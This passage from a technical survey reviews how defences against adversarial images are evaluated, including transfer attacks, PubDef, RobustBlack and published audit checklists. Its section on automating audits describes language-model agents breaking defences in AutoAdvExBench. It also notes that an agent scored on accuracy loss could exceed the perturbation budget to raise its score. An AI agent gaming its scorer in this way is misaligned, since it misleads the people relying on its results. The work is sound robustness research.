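It also risks gradient masking, because a network could satisfy it by flattening the loss only at the training images. The checks on this model therefore matter more than usual.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer on ImageNet and attacked it with perturbations of up to 4/255. For the transfer test, they generated the adversarial examples on a separate, adversarially trained Swin transformer. The table lists the first model's accuracies beside those of the CIFAR-10 defence.

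| | Gradient-regularised model | Ensemble everything everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack | 63.59% | 32.6% |
| White-box PGD | 54% | 54.0% |
| AutoAttack | 51.58% | 61.8% |

The datasets, budgets and sources differ, so only the order within each column matters. For the gradient-regularised model, the transfer attack did the least damage, a direct attack did more, and the suite of attacks did the most. For the other defence, the order is reversed. Plain PGD with more steps did more damage than a suite that already contained two improved versions of PGD, which should have been worrying even without the transfer result.

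Other checks support this conclusion. Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew. Doubling the number of steps for most of AutoAttack's components raised its success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, and adding two more attacks raised it by 0.08. A linear approximation to the loss around each image had an average error about 190 times smaller than in an ordinary network, which is direct evidence against the idea that a jagged loss surface was masking the gradients.

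The single source model was well chosen, since it was robust and shared the target's architecture, but other sources were not tried. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also relied on the variety of attacks in AutoAttack instead of designing one around their own method. A better attack could still lower the 51.58%, though the results show no sign of a collapse like the one on CIFAR-10.

Their work also partly supports the argument from recognisable perturbations. In another experiment, they trained a network so that its gradients lined up with the edges in each picture, without penalising the gradients' size. The network had 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0% for one trained ordinarily and 56.12% for one trained adversarially. Gradients that make visual sense can bring some real robustness, but a network that has them can still be much easier to fool than the best defences.

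### What the published guidance would have caught

Several steps of the audit follow advice that was already years old. In a 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues recommended a source model as similar to the defended one as possible, and suggested removing any layers the defence had added. They also recommended using an adversarially trained source, attacking several sources at once, and keeping examples that the source misclassifies with high confidence. For randomised defences, they advised averaging each gradient over many random draws, and checking that the attack succeeds when the randomness is fixed to a single draw. If it still fails, the attack is probably not working correctly.

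When one component has a useless gradient, the checklist's advice is to approximate that component when computing the gradient but keep the real one when computing the output. The copy with a mean replaces the component in both calculations. The attack's gradients then match the outputs of the model it is attacking, but the attack must still be tested on the real defence at the end.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences. The designers had already tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks. The paper's main advice is to keep the attack simple and to aim it at the whole defence or a function close to it. One of the thirteen also combined several networks. Its reported accuracy was almost 40% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, where no classifier can do better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues removed the operations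 that made its gradients unreliable and cut its accuracy to 5% at a budget of 0.031. Another defence used a deliberately discontinuous activation function. Averaging over 20,000 small perturbations at each step smoothed it out, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* also warns about defences that combine a new method with adversarial training, because training against a weak attack leaves the network open to stronger ones. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100 after adding a little adversarial training, but they trained only on single-step attacks.

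Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned some of this advice into six automatic checks. One measures the loss at 100 points within a tiny distance of the image and raises an alarm if the loss changes by 10% or more on average. The noise in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence would probably trigger it. Another raises an alarm whenever an example fools a simplified copy of the model but not the real one. If the remaining images had fooled the simplified copy that used a mean, this check would have given an evaluator who stopped at 32.6% a reason to continue. Further work did bring the figure down to 11.3%.

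Pintor and colleagues also found a problem with using AutoAttack to measure transfer. When AutoAttack finds no adversarial example on the source model, it returns the original image. The target model usually classifies that image correctly, and the evaluator counts this as resistance to an attack even though the image was unmodified.

Passing all of these checks wouldn't prove robustness. Carlini and colleagues say a useless defence could satisfy their whole list, and Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which find known kinds of bug but can't show that none remain. The guidance is also less independent than the number of papers suggests. Carlini co-wrote all of these guides, Zimmermann and colleagues' test and the audit, and someone outside that group found the audit's mistake.

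### Automating the audit

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. That is a good argument against relying on a fixed suite such as AutoAttack, but it applies less clearly to a language model that can read a new defence's paper and code and write an attack for it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break defences against adversarial examples. It used 51 implementations of published defences and 24 more that teachers had rewritten as clear exercises. For each, the model had to produce a set of adversarial images, and the benchmark scored it by the defence's accuracy on them. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The best agent on the real defences succeeded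 on 21% of them and on 54% of the exercises.

Both sets contain the same kind of defence, so much of the gap probably comes from disorganised research code. People struggle with such code too: Carlini, Rando and colleagues began with 211 varied defences that had public code, and most would not run after a few hours of work. Giving the models the paper that had already broken a defence did not significantly help them, so finding the right idea was not the main obstacle. The models tested were available in early 2025, and current agents are much better at long programming tasks, so the success rates are now badly out of date.

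An automated audit would need the same safeguard as the human one. If an agent's score depends only on how far it lowers a defence's accuracy, the easiest way to get a high score is to exceed the perturbation budget, deliberately or by accident. The check on perturbation size therefore has to run on the finished images, in code the agent can't change.

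## Defences built and judged on transfer attacks alone

A defence does not have to withstand white-box attacks if no attacker can get a copy of the network. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers for this situation. The paper reports that their CIFAR-10 network kept 88.6% accuracy under the strongest of 264 transfer attacks, but 0% under white-box PGD. It is less clear what the 88.6% measures, and whether another choice of attacks would have given a very different figure.

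### An attacker with only public models

Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the attacker can download all the public networks for the task and compute attacks on them, but can't train or fine-tune a network. The attacker can submit some altered images, but not the long series of trial queries that other black-box attacks need. These limits match the measures already available to a service's operator, who can keep the parameters secret, cap the number of queries and watch for suspicious ones. In authentication or malware detection, a single failed attempt may expose the attacker.

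The attacker then chooses one source model and one attack algorithm from a finite set, so Sitawarin and colleagues treat the problem as a game. In a simple version, the defender trains four networks, each on PGD examples from a different source, and picks one at random for each image. If both sides play as well as possible, the defender's expected accuracy is 73.0%. A single network trained on examples from all four sources reached 90.4% to 96.3% accuracy, depending on the source.

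PubDef, the resulting defence, therefore trains one network to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L(\theta, x_i^{adv}, y)\right]$$

where $x_i^{adv}$ is the example from the $i$-th combination of source and algorithm, and $\pi_i$ is its weight. The examples don't depend on θ, so the network can't lower this loss by weakening its own attacks, which was the flaw that ensemble adversarial training tried to fix. They also need computing only once. For a run of 50 epochs, Sitawarin and colleagues put the total cost at about half that of ordinary adversarial training.

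Sitawarin and colleagues sorted the public models into four groups by training method: ordinary training, adversarial training with ℓ∞ perturbations, adversarial training with ℓ2 perturbations, and training for robustness to corruptions such as blur. PubDef uses one source model from each group. They began with the most robust model in each of the three robust groups and an arbitrary ordinary one. They then attacked the trained network with examples transferred from every public model, and swapped in another model from the same group if its attacks did more damage. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet had too few public ℓ2 models, so they used three groups for those datasets.

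### Accuracy with and without attack

For each dataset, the test used 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms. PubDef's training used only PGD examples from three or four of those models, so it left out about 260 of the 264 pairings of model and attack. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and under the most damaging pairing.

| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Adversarially trained, no attack | Adversarially trained, transfer | PubDef, no attack | PubDef, transfer |
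|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 85.3% | 68.8% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% | 63.0% | 36.2% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef is attractive mainly because it keeps nearly all the accuracy of an undefended network on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while adversarial training lowers accuracy by 11 to 17 points.

The adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet also appear in the lists of source models, so some of the "transfer" attacks on them may have been white-box attacks, which makes the comparison under attack less reliable on those two datasets. Sitawarin and colleagues' definition of a transfer attack excludes this, but it seems to have happened, because the 36.2% they report for the ImageNet network is close to the 34.96% that *RobustBlack* lists for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from the same research project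 under white-box AutoAttack. PubDef's advantage on ImageNet is probably much smaller than 27 points. The CIFAR-10 comparison does not have this problem, and PubDef's advantage there is still 20 points.

Each transfer figure is also an average for a single combination, so an attacker who tried several combinations on the same photograph would succeed more often.

### What success on unseen sources shows

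PubDef's accuracy over all 264 combinations was only 1.7 points lower on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet than over the combinations used in training. These results are weaker evidence of generalisation than they appear, because every unseen source belonged to a group that the training had sampled. The procedure for choosing sources also used attacks from all the public models, and led to one source being swapped on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet.

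Leaving out a whole group is a harder test. Sitawarin and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10:

| Sources used in training | Accuracy under the strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|
| All four groups | 88.6% |
| Without ordinary models | 83.4% |
| Without ℓ∞ models | 80.6% |
| Without ℓ2 models | 60.1% |
| Without corruption-robust models | 56.9% |

The strongest attack always came from the missing group of source models. Without ℓ2 or corruption-robust sources, PubDef did worse than the adversarially trained network, which had 68.8% accuracy. PubDef therefore generalises well to new sources of a familiar kind but much less reliably to new kinds. Choosing the sources at random similarly reduced accuracy, which averaged 77.3% with one random model per group and 62.9% when the random choice could miss some groups.

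Generalisation between groups was also one-way. A network trained only on attacks from an ℓ2 source kept more than 80% accuracy under attacks from the ℓ∞ group, but training on an ℓ∞ source gave little protection against the ℓ2 group. The same was true of corruption-robust sources and ordinary ones.

Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred perturbations occupy only a few of the available dimensions, so a handful of examples is enough to cover them. Perturbations from different adversarially trained sources do resemble each other, with an average cosine of 0.23 within the ℓ∞ group and 0.24 within the ℓ2 group. For three randomly chosen images, about 15 dimensions held 90% of the variance within each group. That number may be low partly because each group had only four sources and 11 algorithms. Forty-four perturbations can't span more than 44 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 dimensions,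 however different they are, and algorithms that share a source will tend to produce similar ones.

A shared direction also fails to explain the results for the ordinary models. Their perturbations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.04, yet training on a single ordinary source protected the network from the other eleven. The protection must transfer for some other reason, perhaps because a network can learn to ignore a kind of pattern without having seen every instance of it.

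### What white-box and query attacks add

White-box PGD lowers PubDef's accuracy to 0%, so its gradients are useful for finding adversarial examples and show no sign of masking. PubDef would pass the check that exposed the defended Inception v3, because the direct attack lowers its accuracy far more than any transfer attack does. The network has adversarial examples that attacks on public models don't find.

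A query attack gives a rough estimate of how far each network's decision boundary is from the images. HopSkipJump searches for the smallest perturbation that changes a network's label, using only the predicted labels. With 1,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image, the average ℓ∞ perturbation it found was about 7/255 for the undefended network, 12/255 for PubDef and 39/255 for the adversarially trained network. These are only upper limits on the distance to the boundary, but they suggest that PubDef moved the boundary much farther from the images in the directions found by attacking public models, and only slightly farther in other directions.

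Square Attack, which also uses the network's scores, cut PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8% with 1,000 queries, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained network. Sitawarin and colleagues then added random noise to every input, a known defence against query attacks. PubDef's accuracy under Square Attack rose to 79.8%, slightly above the 78.9% of the adversarially trained network with the same noise. The noise probably disrupted the attack's search, since a little noise can't have removed the adversarial examples that PGD finds so easily. An attack that averaged over repeated queries might succeed more often.

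PubDef's protection thus depends on the attacker lacking a good source model. Sitawarin and colleagues warn that a well-funded attacker could collect data and train a private one. They also tested attacks crafted against four public models at once, but the best of these left 91.7% accuracy and so did less damage than the best attack from a single source. A second PubDef network trained from another random seed would be a more worrying source, because networks that share a training method tend to share adversarial examples. The threat model assumes that the attacker has no such network. But if PubDef became popular and one operator published a trained network, it would count as a public model, and the threat model would allow attacks crafted on it.

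### Small budgets and defended targets

*RobustBlack* argues that most research on black-box attacks has used conditions that make the attacks look more effective. It lists the experiments behind ten explanations of transfer and finds that many used large perturbation budgets and half had no defended target. Its own tests use ImageNet, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and defended networks from a public leaderboard.

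Attacks that worked well on undefended models did badly on defended ones. LGV, for example, trains its source model further at a high learning rate and saves many versions along the way, so that the perturbation does not depend on any single version. With an undefended source, it changed the predicted label of 87.39% of images on an undefended ResNet-50 but only 2.17% on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. *RobustBlack* concludes that even simple adversarial training is enough to defend against most black-box attacks.

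That conclusion depends on the source model. When *RobustBlack* replaced undefended sources with robust ones, success rates rose by about 6.4 percentage points on average against defended targets and fell by 35 points against an undefended ResNet-50. Against Swin-L, a large defended transformer, the success rate of one attack that randomly varies the source's skip connections rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. The rate for BASES, which uses feedback from the target to adjust the weight given to each of several sources, rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. White-box AutoAttack succeeded against Swin-L on 25.98% of images, so BASES reached about a twentieth of the white-box success rate with undefended sources and about half with robust ones.

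LGV hardly benefited from the robust source because its extra training destroyed the source's robustness before the attack began. *RobustBlack* found a robust accuracy of 0% for every version of the source that LGV had collected. Attacks computed on these versions still fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on 81.34% of images but the defended ResNet-18 on only 2.78%, much as attacks from an ordinary source would. An evaluator who labels a source "robust" therefore has to check the network that computes the attack rather than the one it started from.

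Measurements of loss gradients support this. On 1,000 images, *RobustBlack* found that the gradients of defended targets aligned better with those of robust source models than with those of undefended ones, even across very different architectures.

Weak transfer attacks can also fail to separate defences that differ widely in robustness. AutoAttack had success rates of 50.53%, 43.84% and 42.87% against three adversarially trained ResNets, in order of increasing size. A multi-step momentum attack transferred from an undefended source had success rates of 1.28%, 1.68% and 1.34% against the same networks. These transfer rates are too low to show that the smallest network is clearly the easiest to fool.

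### Defences that resist one kind of perturbation

In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 23 transfer attacks against nine defences, and later added PubDef and a commercial image-labelling service. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that four undefended networks all classified correctly, and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255.

The table gives error rates for four of the defences. DiffPure adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove the perturbation too. NRP is a network trained to clean altered images. The CDA attack trains a generator network to produce perturbations, and the RFA attack computes them on an adversarially trained source model.

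| Defence | No attack | PGD | CDA | RFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 8.3% | 13.1% | 62.0% | 69.4% |
| NRP | 9.8% | 78.9% | 3.9% | 21.0% |
| Adversarial training | 22.2% | 22.1% | 26.0% | 62.0% |
| PubDef | 4.6% | 48.7% | 98.1% | 62.7% |

DiffPure is the best defence under PGD and NRP is by far the worst, but under CDA NRP is the best and DiffPure fails on most images. DiffPure's designers had reported better white-box robustness than adversarial training, but Zhao and colleagues conclude that it gives "a false sense of security". They attribute the reversal to the kind of perturbation each defence was built around. DiffPure removes fine-grained noise but leaves the smooth, large-scale patterns that CDA produces, while NRP's designers trained it on such patterns.

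NRP's 3.9% figure for CDA is somewhat suspect. NRP made fewer errors on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones, the same warning sign seen in label leaking, so the figure is not evidence of general robustness.

The budget limits what the table shows about DiffPure and PubDef. The 16/255 perturbations are four times as large as those in the ImageNet test where PubDef did well. CDA succeeded against an undefended DenseNet121 on 99.2% of images at 16/255 but 45.4% at 8/255, so DiffPure might do far better at the smaller budget. Attacks other than RFA barely raised the adversarially trained network's error, even at 16/255, and almost all of its 22% error was there before the attack.

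Zhao and colleagues also tested a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision, and counted any change in the top label as a success. With 100 images per attack, success rates ranged from 55% for plain PGD to 94% for one of the generator-based attacks. The service uses its own set of labels, and some of the changes may be between near-synonyms. A trial with random noise of the same size would show how many of the changes are of this kind.

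### When a newer attack is a weaker test

Recent attacks often fail to beat older ones, but a designer who wants a demanding test will probably pick a recent attack on the assumption that it is stronger. Several attacks compute the gradient on altered copies of the image, such as resized or shifted ones, and average the results. Zhao and colleagues found that papers had compared new attacks that used many copies with old ones that used only one. The VT attack with 20 copies beat the older DI attack with one copy by 68.6% to 65.4%. When both used 20 copies, DI won by 76.5% to 68.6%.

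Running an attack for more steps can also make it transfer less well. The momentum-based attacks reached their best transfer within about ten steps, and further steps sometimes lowered it. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting transfer against the number of steps, which would show whether an evaluator had stopped an attack too early or run it too long.

In a 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues found the same problem in newer work. VMI-FGSM, which steadies each step by sampling gradients from nearby images, averaged a 52.7% success rate across 13 networks and defences, including the source model. Two later attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to comparisons that left out the strongest existing attacks.

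The large benchmarks don't always rank attacks the same way. Admix, which blends in a little of another photograph, did worst in its group when Zhao and colleagues gave every attack five copies, but it beat DI by 56.6% to 49.6% in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The most likely reason is again the number of copies. Rankings can also change between datasets. In the PubDef tests, an attack on the source's internal features was the weakest on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but the strongest on CIFAR-10, and plain PGD did better than most of the more elaborate methods.

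However, some new attacks are much stronger and can overturn an earlier verdict on a defence. OPS, which randomly varies both the image and the source model, averaged 91.2% in the same benchmark. Using an undefended source, it raised the adversarially trained target's error rate to 60.9%. That rate was about 40% under weak attacks, and no other attack in the gradient-based and image-transforming groups raised it above 51%. DiffPure's error rate was 8.7% under the basic multi-step attack and 88.9% under OPS. DiffPure therefore looked better than adversarial training under the basic attack but much worse under OPS, the same reversal that Zhao and colleagues found with CDA.

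### One ranking, reversed three ways

*RobustBlack* provides a cleaner example because its tables allow a comparison that changes one condition at a time. One defence is an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the least robust network in the study. The other is an ensemble that combines a robust transformer with an undefended network to keep accuracy high on unaltered images. The table gives the share of labels that each attack changed. MI-FGSM is the momentum attack, and TI-FGSM smooths the gradient so that the perturbation still works when the image shifts slightly.

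| Attack, source and budget | Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, undefended WideResNet-50-2, 4/255 | 1.28% | 2.03% |
| TI-FGSM, same source and budget | 2.26% | 1.76% |
| MI-FGSM, same source, 16/255 | 12.40% | 6.23% |
| MI-FGSM, undefended WideResNet-101-2, 4/255 | 0.98% | 2.00% |
| MI-FGSM, robust WideResNet-101-2, 4/255 | 12.44% | 7.59% |
| White-box AutoAttack, 4/255 | 50.53% | 25.48% |

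The ResNet-18 looks like the better defence when tested with momentum attacks from undefended sources at 4/255. Changing any one of the attack, the budget or the source puts the ensemble ahead. The reversal under TI-FGSM is only half a percentage point on 5,000 images, so it could be chance, but the other two reversals are far too large to be chance.

*RobustBlack* suggests that the ensemble does poorly because its undefended member shares weaknesses with undefended sources. Attacks from a robust source exploit different weaknesses, and the ResNet-18's closer decision boundary makes it more vulnerable to them. In the linear example, the ensemble would have the larger cosine with an undefended source, and the ResNet-18 would have the smaller distance $d$. The few successes at a small budget depend on alignment, and distance matters more as the budget grows.

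White-box AutoAttack ranks the defences in the same order as transfer attacks from the robust source. Attacks from the undefended source also give this order at 16/255, the sort of budget that *RobustBlack* criticises. At 4/255, attacks from an undefended source fooled each defence on about 2% of images or fewer, and those few images put the defences in the wrong order. A small budget makes a transfer test more realistic, but the test then needs a strong source.
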